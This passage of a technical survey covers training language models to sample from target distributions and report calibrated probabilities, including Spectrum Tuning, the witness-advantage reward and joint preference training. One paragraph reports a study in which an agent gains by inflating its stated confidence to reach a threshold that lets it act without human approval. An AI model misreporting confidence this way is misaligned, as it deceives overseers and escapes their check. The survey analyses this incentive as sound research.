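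A training sequence usually contains a description of one task and then many outputs in random order, each with its own input if the task needs one. The log loss applies only to the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the examples alone.

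Suppose that a task's outputs are A or B, and that across tasks every share of A from 0% to 100% is equally common. After eight As and two Bs, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss for the next output is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75% A. A model that predicts 100% A incurs a heavy loss whenever B appears, and one that stays at 50% makes no use of the first ten outputs.

Sorensen and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on tasks from sources not used in training. The table gives averages over the three models. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two distributions by averaging the KL divergence of each from their midpoint. The last three rows come from 22 tasks whose answers a program can check.

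| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on multiple-choice tasks with examples (Spectrum-tuned = 1) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the same tasks (Spectrum-tuned = 1) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 samples, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Same, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
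| Same, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's probabilities. In the first two rows, the three kinds of model picked the right option about equally often, but the instruction-tuned models assigned much worse probabilities. When Gemma predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, all three versions were right 40% to 43% of the time. The ECE was 0.015 for the base model, 0.223 for the instruction-tuned one and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning.

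The improvement over the base models is smaller but fairly consistent. The Spectrum-tuned models had lower log loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other, while on free text they usually tied. They came closer to the target distribution than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, did equally well in 10 and were worse in one.

Spectrum Tuning helped most when the prompt contained only a description. Base models produced varied answers, but fewer than 20% were valid. Instruction-tuned models usually gave valid answers but repeated themselves. After Spectrum Tuning, more than 60% of the answers were valid and about half of those were distinct.

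These models do not replace a chat assistant. On standard capability tests, they performed like their base models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. On one set of open-ended chat requests, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma produced more distinct valid replies, as rated by human judges, than either the base or the instruction-tuned version. On a second set, it did no better than the base model prompted with four example conversations, partly because it often failed to meet requirements such as "in five words".

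The researchers also fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the base weights. The resulting models matched the target distributions just as well, with a divergence of 0.069, and gave 33.4 distinct valid answers from a description. Instruction tuning had therefore not permanently removed the models' ability to spread their answers. The comparison does not show how well the models still followed instructions after this fine-tuning.

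### Errors in both directions

Fine-tuning on a limited sample can leave a model's distribution too narrow or too broad. Skobelev and colleagues measure both errors with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is 0.68 for an 80/20 target. A 99/1 model has a collision probability of 0.98, which is 1.44 times the target's, so it is too narrow. A 50/50 model has a collision probability of 0.50, which is 0.74 times the target's, so it is too broad, or *over-dispersed*.

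If several training runs on different samples give an answer i the probabilities p̂_i, the average collision probability is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i\hat p_i^2=\sum_i(\mathbb{E}\,\hat p_i)^2+\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i).$$

The variance is never negative, so noise makes models too narrow on average even if their mean prediction is correct. If two runs end at 90% and 70% for A, their mean is the correct 80%, but their mean collision probability is 0.70, above the correct 0.68. If the runs instead end at 80% and 60%, perhaps because the model started from an even split, the mean collision probability is 0.60, so the models are too broad on average. The direction of the error therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the data.

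Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence of the model from the target:

$$|C_{model}-C_{target}|\le\sqrt{D_{KL}(target\,\|\,model)}.$$

Minimizing the log loss also minimizes this divergence, so a model close enough to the optimum must have nearly the right diversity. The bound can be loose. For the 99/1 model, it allows a difference of 0.65, but the actual difference is 0.30. A model can also have the right diversity without being close to the optimum. One that answers A 20% of the time and B 80% has exactly the right collision probability but assigns the wrong probability to each answer.

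They tested these predictions on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two American opinion surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question, and the training answers came from individual respondents. Before training, three of the models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had ratios close to 1.

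Small data sets made Qwen3.5-2B worse. Its ratio on one American survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before recovering. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. The answers also became more accurate. With all the data (up to 4.7 million examples), the median TV distance from the respondents' answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

The median ratios were also close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08, for respondents left out of both training and validation. But they had answered the same questions as the training respondents. The result shows that the log loss can teach a model a population's answers to known questions, whereas the held-out tasks of Sorensen and colleagues test whether the skill extends to new questions.

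Over-dispersion was clearest in programming. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on accepted human solutions to contest problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. Here the ratio compares the average similarity between two model-written programs with that between two human-written ones.

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
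|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |

All four ratios moved closer to 1, some from above and others from below. The starting values for the Qwen models are less reliable because they cover only the minority of programs that Python could parse. Still, simply raising entropy would have moved these two models further from the human solutions.

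### What the data have to represent

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching its training data, including the data's faults. SFT on narrow data can therefore cause much of the narrowing found in released models.

To test the effect of the data, Sorensen and colleagues trained base models in the same format on 3,900 sequences from tests of knowledge and skills. The average divergence from the target distributions rose from 0.083 to 0.111, so training with the same log loss made the match worse. With an equal number of sequences from their own collection, the divergence was 0.086, and with all 38,800 it fell to 0.069. A developer should therefore check the spread of answers in the training data before blaming the loss.

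Skobelev and colleagues compared their models with the unweighted answers of survey respondents, which can differ from those of the wider population. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 90% of the first and 70% of the second prefer A, so 80% of the population does. If the first group supplies 80% of the respondents, 86% of the sample prefers A, and a prediction of 86% gives the lowest log loss on that sample.

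A developer who knows the groups' true sizes can correct this by weighting the loss. Multiplying the loss by 0.5/0.8 for respondents from the first group and by 0.5/0.2 for those from the second moves the optimum back to 80%. The weighting adds noise, because each respondent from the second group now counts four times as much as one from the first. It also cannot correct for differences within a group between people who answered the survey and people who declined.

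## Rewarding samples for matching a target distribution

Fine-tuning with the log loss raises the probability of prescribed answers. A developer can instead let the model write its own answers and reward them, as RLVR does for mathematics problems. But a request for a random draw has no correct answer to check. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, both are valid replies, and the only mistake is to give one of them too often. A useful reward therefore has to depend on many samples at once.

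### Why GRPO cancels a score for the whole group

GRPO draws a group of G samples for each prompt, and each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If every sample's reward is the negative of the TV distance between the group's answers and the target distribution, all the rewards in the group are equal, so every advantage is zero. Arabi and colleagues tried this reward for ten steps, and the gradient was zero at every step.

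One workaround splits 256 samples into four subgroups of 64 and compares each subgroup's score with the average of the four. This gives a nonzero signal, but common and rare answers in the same subgroup still get the same advantage.

The workaround also has the wrong optimum. It rewards a small distance between the target and 64 draws, but even a perfect sampler's draws differ from the target by chance. Suppose one answer has a target probability of 90%, and 64 others share the remaining 10% equally. A perfect sampler's expected distance is 0.106, while a model that always gives the common answer has a distance of exactly 0.100 and so earns a higher reward.

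### A separate reward for each sample

Arabi and colleagues instead reward each sample according to how rare its answer is among the others. If sample i gives the answer x_i, its reward is

$$r_i=2\,\bigl(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where q is the target and p̂₋ᵢ(x_i) is the share of the other G − 1 samples that give the same answer. The reward is positive for answers that are too rare and negative for answers that are too common. They call it the *witness advantage*, after the witness function, a statistical tool that shows where two distributions differ.

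The formula comes from the squared distance between the model's probabilities p and the target:

$$D(p)=\sum_x\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2,\qquad -\nabla D=2\sum_x\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)\nabla p(x).$$

A policy-gradient method treats the reward r(x) as a fixed number. Since p∇ln p = ∇p, its expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[r(x)\nabla\ln p(x)\bigr]=\sum_x r(x)\,\nabla p(x).$$

The two expressions are equal if r(x) = 2(q(x) − p(x)). The trainer usually doesn't know p(x), because a model can word the same answer in many ways. But the trainer can estimate p(x_i) as the share of the other samples that give the same answer as sample i. The other samples are independent of sample i, so this estimate equals p(x_i) on average. With this estimate, the expected update before GRPO subtracts the group's average reward is exactly the direction that reduces D fastest, for any group of two or more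 samples.

D is also the excess expected Brier loss. If outcomes follow q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,B(p,y)=\sum_x\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2+1-\sum_x q(x)^2.$$

The last two terms do not depend on the model. For a 70/30 target they add up to 0.42, and a model that answers 90/10 loses another 0.08. The reward therefore trains the model's sampling probabilities with the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, without ever computing it. Cross-entropy training does the same with the log score, but it needs the model's probability for every possible answer, while this reward needs only counts.

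The witness advantage takes a sample's reward and subtracts the answer's frequency among the other samples, whereas inverse probability scaling divides the reward by the answer's frequency.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is 70/30 and a group of ten samples contains nine As and one B.

| Answer | Share among the other nine | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each A | 8/9 | 2(0.7 − 0.889) = −0.38 | −0.10 |
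| The B | 0 | 2(0.3 − 0) = +0.60 | +0.88 |

The average reward is −0.28, and the update moves probability from A to B, as it should.

If all ten samples are A, each gets −0.60, which equals the average, so the model learns nothing. A model that gives B with probability 1% produces at least one B in 47% of groups of 64. GPT-4o, which made A more than two million times as likely as B in the test described earlier, would almost never produce one. A model like this would first need another kind of training, such as fine-tuning on sampled answers, to make B reasonably common.

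Arabi and colleagues treat unusable replies as one more answer, with a target probability of zero. If the tenth sample in the example had been unusable instead of B, its reward would have been 0, or +0.34 after subtracting the average, so the training step would have made unusable replies more likely. A model at the optimum never gives unusable replies, but a developer should monitor how often they occur during training.

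Distance from the target is a better measure of progress than average reward, which can fall as the model approaches the target. At the 70/30 target the expected reward is zero, but a model that answers 60/40 has an expected reward of 2(0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.04. Training still moves the 60/40 model towards the target, because the update treats the rewards as fixed even though they change with the model.

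### The bias from subtracting the average

Subtracting an average normally leaves the expected update unchanged, but only if the average doesn't depend on the sample's own answer. Here it does. Each B raises the frequency that the trainer counts for every other B, which lowers their rewards and so the average. Arabi and colleagues show that the expected update becomes

$$-\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla D+\frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\sum_x p(x)^2.$$

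The second term increases the collision probability, the chance that two samples agree, so it narrows the distribution slightly. For a 70/30 target, the optimum moves to 72.5/27.5 with groups of ten and to 70.3/29.7 with groups of 64. For groups of size G ≥ 3, the shift is at most 1/(G − 2) in TV distance, or 0.016 for groups of 64. In groups of two, the frequencies cancel out, and the best policy is always to give the most likely answer. If the trainer counted each sample in its own frequency, the bound on the shift would double.

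A KL penalty can cause a larger bias. Arabi and colleagues used one with β = 0.02. For a question with two possible answers, if the reference policy gives A a probability of 99% and the target is 70%, minimizing D plus an exact KL penalty of this weight gives A a probability of 71.8%. With β = 0.1, it would be 78%.

### Why the sign of the error is not enough

A simpler reward would give +1 to answers that are too rare and −1 to answers that are too common. If the trainer knew the model's probabilities exactly, this reward would reduce the TV distance. But it fails on rare answers when the trainer has to estimate those probabilities from a group of samples.

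With 64 samples, the smallest nonzero frequency among the other 63 is 1/63, or 1.6%. An answer therefore gets +1 if no other sample gives it and −1 if any does, whether its target is 0.1% or 1%, so the model cannot learn the difference between these targets. The expected reward stays positive until the model gives the answer about 1.1% of the time, which is 11 times the 0.1% target.

The full reward for the 0.1% answer is +0.002 if no other sample gives it and about −0.03 if one other does. These rewards average to zero when the model gives that answer 0.1% of the time.

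Arabi and colleagues found the predicted failure on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. The median TV distance at the end of training was 0.60 when they used only the reward's sign and 0.10 when they used the full reward. On other distributions, the two did about equally well (0.15 and 0.13). The sign would probably be enough for a survey question with five common answers. Arabi and colleagues omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation because the size of the reward matters for rare answers.

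### Results on mathematical distributions

In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps, which took about an hour on one GPU. The prompts described 80 targets from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions, and asked for a single draw. The tests included new parameters for the same families and 100 targets from five new families, such as the highest of several dice. The errors in the table are median excess TV, the distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show. The first two rows exclude the Zipf targets.

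| Measure | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Error on new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Error on new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training matched the familiar families more closely, but it lowered the model's score by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. With the witness advantage, both scores stayed within the margin of error of the untrained model's.

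Training with cross-entropy does not have to damage a model's other abilities this much. Arabi and colleagues did not tune their cross-entropy run to preserve those abilities. Its learning rate was five times as high as in the reinforcement learning runs, and it had no KL penalty. They note that *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* trained small adapters for at most 50 steps with a similar loss and reported little change on a conversation test. Several of the models that Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned also kept their mathematical ability. The comparison shows that the witness advantage can preserve a model's abilities, but a fair test of the two losses would use the same KL penalty and a tuned learning rate for both.

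The trained model was still far from a perfect sampler on new families, and the improvement was uneven:

| New family | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic series | 0.606 | 0.139 |
| Discrete triangular | 0.299 | 0.221 |
| Highest of several dice | 0.662 | 0.436 |
| Hypergeometric | 0.654 | 0.564 |
| Number of empty boxes | 0.615 | 0.623 |

Results improved most for the logarithmic series, which resembles the geometric distributions in the training data. Both start at 1, and larger numbers are steadily less likely.

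Another run suggests that some of this transfer was only a change in the model's default outputs. Arabi and colleagues trained a model on a single geometric target, using prompts in the format of the test. Its median error on the new families was 0.397, lower than the 0.447 of a model trained on all 80 targets in that format. But the single-target model got worse on dice and hypergeometric targets, while the 80-target model improved on all five new families. The single-target model also didn't adjust to the parameter in the prompt, so its samples were accurate only near the value used in training. A model can therefore have a low median error because it has learned one useful shape, even if it does not follow the stated probabilities.

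The test prompts for new families listed the valid outcomes, which the model could have copied. Without the list, about three quarters of the typical improvement remained. But on hypergeometric prompts in the original format, which did not name the outcomes, the error barely changed and the share of usable replies fell from 64% to 40%.

Matching the target sometimes requires narrowing the distribution. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and the trained model gave it 4.1%. That is still eight times too high, but it adds only 0.003 to the expected Brier loss, so correcting it further would barely increase the reward. An entropy bonus that did not depend on the target raised the error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663.

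The subgroup workaround did not lower the median TV distance on the training targets. On new families, it removed 25% to 31% of the error, depending on the group size, compared with 34% to 39% for the witness advantage. The margins of error overlapped, so the evidence for separate rewards is much stronger on the training targets than on new families.

### Results on opinion questions

In another experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on 1,600 prompts. Half described coloured balls in an urn, and half came from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered opinion questions. Each prompt listed the options with their probabilities and asked the model for one draw. No opinion question appeared in both training and testing. The table shows median excess TV, and the trained model's figures are averages over three training runs.

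| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New urns | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| New opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences of demographic groups | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, probabilities removed | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The trained model followed stated odds on new opinion questions almost perfectly, and did better than the untrained Llama model, which is about five times larger. The skill also carried over to the book task, a kind of question that did not appear in training. In the last row, the model had to work out the distribution from the balls in the urn or from the respondent's country. Its error also fell there, which suggests that it learned to do more than copy numbers from the prompt into its probabilities.

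This training lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points, more than the 0.8-point margin of error. The change in IFEval score was within its margin of error. The prompts and the length of training both differed from the main experiment, so the reason for the MMLU drop is unclear.

The method also worked on answers that the model had to construct. Given a parent and a list of children, the model had to name two siblings, choosing every pair with equal probability. Training reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.36. In the first of two runs, the share of valid pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws rose from 71% to 93%.

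### When only one outcome is known

So far, we have assumed that the trainer knows the whole target distribution. Often the trainer has only one outcome per prompt, such as one respondent's answer, or learns only whether the model's own answer was right.

If the trainer has only one observed outcome y, it can replace q(x_i) in the reward with 1 if x_i = y and 0 otherwise. If 70% of respondents answer A, this value averages 0.7 for A, so the expected update stays the same. *this-that-model-1.0*, a 2026 report on a model that chooses between listed options, uses the same idea to estimate the expected Brier score from several draws and one observed outcome, and credits each draw with its own part of the estimate.

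If the trainer learns only whether the chosen answer a was right, and the model can report its probability p_a for that answer, the reward can be

$$r_a=c_a-p_a,$$

where c_a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short proof that its expected update follows half the gradient of the Brier score:

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\ln p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2.$$

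In the earlier example, a model cannot tell apart a set of questions where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If the model gives A a probability of 90%, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for A and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 for B, so training shifts probability from A to B. Both averages are zero when the model gives A 60% and B 40%. This reward puts the 60/40 split in the sampling probabilities themselves, whereas under RLCR the best policy always answers A and states a confidence of 60%. A user who wants the most accurate answer can still pick the most probable option.

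The Brier score itself does not work as the reward for a sampled answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60% and two wrong ones have 30% and 10%. Scoring each probability as a forecast of whether that answer is right gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for the correct answer, 0.91 for the first wrong answer and 0.99 for the second. The least likely wrong answer gets the highest reward, because a low probability is a good forecast for a wrong answer. With only two options, the rewards are equal and the gradient is zero. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) proves that wrong answers always get at least as much reward as the correct one, and that the log score has the same fault. The Brier score does work as a loss if the trainer differentiates it with respect to the model's probabilities.

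In October 2026, Gan, Lee and Kang tested the reward c_a − p_a in *SanSi*. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model gives a probability for each listed option without writing any text. They trained it with supervision for 200 steps, then with the reward for 800 steps, sampling 32 answers per question. For questions with several human labels, c_a was the share of annotators who chose the answer. For unanswerable questions, c_a was the same for every option. They compared this with 1,000 supervised steps on the same data, using the sum of the log and Brier scores as the loss.

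| Measure | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Confident answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| TV distance from annotators' shares | 0.278 | 0.288 |

The reward preserved accuracy and lowered ECE in all three training runs. It may not account for all of the improvement in calibration, because the supervised loss also included the log score. The difference on unanswerable questions is less certain, because results with the reward varied widely between runs. Both models remained far from the annotators' shares, so a proper score on the probabilities did not ensure a close match on test questions.

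Antunes and colleagues recommend the reward only when the trainer sees just the outcome of the chosen action. For example, an office that sends a letter to the wrong department may learn that the department was wrong without learning which one was right. When the trainer knows the correct answer, applying the scoring rule directly has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise.

### Larger models and free text

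The evidence on training language models with the witness advantage comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which had not been trained this way, had larger errors on the new mathematical families, so the problem does not disappear at that size. Whether the same training would correct those errors, and how much it would weaken the models' other abilities, remains untested. The replies were also short, with at most 24 tokens in the main experiment, so the results do not cover models that reason before they answer.

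The exact-match reward only works for answers that a program can count. Two stories are almost never identical, so each would have a frequency of zero among the other samples. Arabi and colleagues suggest replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity and representing the target by example texts. The reward would then be twice the difference between a sample's average similarity to the examples and its average similarity to the other samples. They have not tested this version, which would depend heavily on the similarity measure. Embeddings can miss disagreement, so a reward based on them might be nearly the same for a balanced set of arguments as for a one-sided one.

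## Combining a scoring rule with preference training

Developers who want accurate distributions usually also want an assistant that follows instructions. Preference training can narrow the distributions, and some of the models trained to sample accurately lost other abilities. Whether one model can do both depends on whether the scoring rule and preference training change the same probabilities in opposite directions.

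### When the two aims are compatible

The probability of a reply y is the probability of the answer a it gives, times the probability of that particular wording:

$$\pi(y\,|\,x)=p(a\,|\,x)\;\pi(y\,|\,a,x).$$

Instructions determine which answers are valid and what a good reply looks like, while a target distribution only sets how probability is divided among the valid answers. Suppose a prompt asks for A or B with 70/30 odds. A reward of 1 for any valid reply and 0 for any other does not conflict with a log score on the choice between A and B. The best policy never gives an invalid reply and splits its answers 70/30, however the developer weights the two terms.

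The second penalty that Dierking and colleagues propose works similarly for rewards in general, because it changes only the shares of the viewpoints. Using it lowers the value of the RLHF objective. With an even reference and β = 0.1, moving to an 80/20 split lowers the objective by 0.02 if raters reward both answers equally. If the reward gap is ln 4, the objective falls by 0.23, mainly because a fifth of the replies now receive 1.39 less reward.

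*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) applies the same division of labour to agents that can complete a task in several ways. It sets target odds only between successful options. If the reference policy chooses one successful option 15 times as often as another and the target odds are even, training has to shift their log-odds by ln 15, or about 2.7.

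### How an added reward changes the best report

The aims conflict when a reward depends on the probability itself. Suppose a model states a confidence q that its answer is right, the true probability is p, and the reward is the negative Brier score plus λq. The expected reward is

$$-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)+\lambda q,$$

which is highest at q = p + λ/2, or at 1 if that is lower. With λ = 0.2, a model that is right 60% of the time should say 70%. A reward model that gives 0.5 more for full confidence than for none, rising evenly in between, would move the best report to 85%.

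Near 0 and 1, the same bonus shifts the optimal report less under the log score than under the Brier score. The optimal report under the log score satisfies q − p = λq(1 − q), so with λ = 0.2 a true probability of 60% becomes 65% and one of 95% becomes 96%. Under the Brier score, the 95% would become 100%.

If a smooth bonus f(q) that depends on the reported probability q is added to a proper score, honest reporting stays optimal for every belief p only if f is constant. The expected proper score has zero slope at q = p, so the bonus gives the total expected reward a slope of f′(p) there. The correctness reward in RLCR avoids this problem because it depends on the answer and not on the stated confidence.

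Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a common case in which an agent may act without human approval if its stated confidence is high enough. If the threshold is 90% and acting alone is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier score, exaggerating up to the threshold increases the agent's expected reward whenever (0.9 − p)² is below 0.04, where p is the true probability. The agent therefore does best by reporting 90% for every true probability between 70% and 90%. In an experiment with 540 configurations, they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, and the results supported all five of their predictions. They also cite older research on forecasting contests, which found that rewarding only the winner encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

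The same conflict affects sampled answers. Let s be the probability of A, with a 70/30 target and an extra reward λ each time the model answers A. With the log score, the developer maximizes

$$0.7\ln s+0.3\ln(1-s)+\lambda s,$$

and the optimum satisfies s − 0.7 = λs(1 − s). The table compares this with two other ways of enforcing the target, each with a weight of 1. The Brier column applies to the witness advantage, and the last column to the penalty that Dierking and colleagues propose, in both cases without a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

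| Reward λ for answer A | Log score | Brier score | Reverse KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 82.5% | 79% |
| 1 | 84% | 95% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 100% | above 99.9999% |

Under the log score, the minority answer's share shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty for dropping the answer is infinite. When λ is large, the share is roughly 0.3/λ. Under the Brier score, the share reaches zero at λ = 1.2. Under the reverse KL penalty, it stays positive but falls exponentially. Dierking and colleagues note this limitation of their penalty. It guarantees that no viewpoint with a positive target vanishes, but a large reward gap can leave a viewpoint with very little probability.

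Two objectives can interfere during training even when their optima are compatible. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions when a model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to be its more confident ones. Training for accuracy favours those confident responses, which raises average confidence when calibration requires lowering it.

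### Joint training with a likelihood term

InstructGPT is an early example of a joint loss. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse on public language tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP, both of which test reading comprehension. They added the pretraining objective to the RLHF objective,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\ln\pi(x),$$

with γ = 27.8 and eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. This reduced the losses. The weight needs tuning, however. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes the same technique and warns that too large a coefficient impedes preference training, while too small a one barely helps.

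The added pretraining term is a strictly proper score, but it scores predictions of web text. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows why the choice of data matters, using a model that mixes an old behaviour, with share b, and a new one. If the two do not overlap and a fraction ρ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the log loss is lowest at b = ρ. Training only on new data therefore drives the old behaviour's share to zero, even if the model could already reproduce that behaviour perfectly. Web text contains few chat prompts with answers in known proportions, so the term probably does little to protect those proportions.

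A likelihood term on the preferred responses is closer to what a survey question needs. In the earlier example, where eight of ten raters chose A, the reference policy was even and β was 0.1, DPO's optimum was 99.9999%. The likelihood term adds

$$-c\,\bigl(0.8\ln s+0.2\ln(1-s)\bigr),$$

which is lowest at s = 0.8 whatever the reference policy.

| Weight c of the likelihood term | Best probability of A |
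|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 85.1% |
| 1 | 82.6% |

A modest weight removes most of the narrowing in this example because DPO's gradient at β = 0.1 is small relative to the likelihood term's. But the example assumes several labels for the pair. If a single rater chose A, both terms would push A's probability towards 100%. And with more than two answers, how often an answer wins depends on which pairs the developer collected.

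Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this combination on Qwen3.5-4B, using a version of DPO that averages over tokens and a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5. The probability of the preferred responses hardly changed, as intended, and more than 96% of the growth in the preference margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. On three tasks about company filings, accuracy over eight runs fell by 0.6 points for extracting details from a passage, 3.5 for writing tool calls and 30 for assigning queries to one of five labels.

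The preference data contained no examples of the labelling task, so the likelihood term did not directly protect the model's answers on that task. But the data contained no examples of the extraction task either, and that task was barely harmed. Yuan ran no control without the likelihood term, so the study cannot show whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it. It does show that keeping the probabilities of the preferred responses stable does not necessarily protect other tasks.

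### Joint training with a target for each answer

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which uses separate terms in a single loss for the two aims. The model first writes a token for an opinion, such as "very bad job", and then a response that expresses it. A calibration term fits the opinion token's probabilities to the survey shares. A DPO term compares responses only after the opinion is given, so it has no direct effect on how often the model chooses each opinion.

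The experiments trained two small, older models on synthetic conversations based on GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance from the answers of American respondents, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |

DPO moved both models away from the survey, while GDPO brought them closer than SFT had. With GDPO, Pythia's responses also matched the stated opinion in 58% of cases, compared with 47% for both SFT and DPO. When Yao and colleagues trained with each term alone, the calibration term accounted for the better match to the survey. The comparison favours GDPO somewhat, because its loss contains the exact survey shares and DPO's does not. GDPO also needs data that labels the opinion behind each response, and a separate model for each population.

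Dierking and colleagues avoid the opinion token by having a language model rate each free-text reply on a seven-point scale between two opposing values. They reward replies whose position is too rare relative to the target distribution, and add an ordinary reward for one side of a different pair of values. In one run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the first pair fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In a second run, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both pairs and the ordinary reward pulled their answers to one side.

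To use fewer samples, this method pools the replies to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target. A model can therefore match a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. That may be enough for balance across a whole service, but it does not produce a distribution of answers to any single question.

Soft Preference Learning, by Slocum and colleagues, also changes the joint objective, but it has no separate target for the shares.

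### Repairing calibration after alignment

Many developers have only the finished model. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four such models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) uses the ordinary log loss on the letter of the correct answer. A second version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the question and adds a calibration term. For this term, they group questions by the model's confidence and measure the accuracy of each group. The term then moves the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

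The table shows results on new questions from the same three data sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
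| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

CFT reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% without lowering accuracy. It also preserved most of the effects of preference training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the CFT models' replies won 46% to 62% of comparisons with the original models' replies. Scores on Arena-Hard changed by less than one point.

CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear than it appears from the table. The ECE there covers only the top answer. Xiao and colleagues also report a class-wise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all four options, and by that measure temperature scaling beat CFT for all four models on the same questions. On a data set not used for training, CFT had the lower top-answer ECE for OLMo-2 and Mistral, temperature scaling had the lower one for Vicuna, and the two were level for Llama. Temperature scaling is therefore the better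 method to try first for a developer who needs only calibrated multiple-choice answers.

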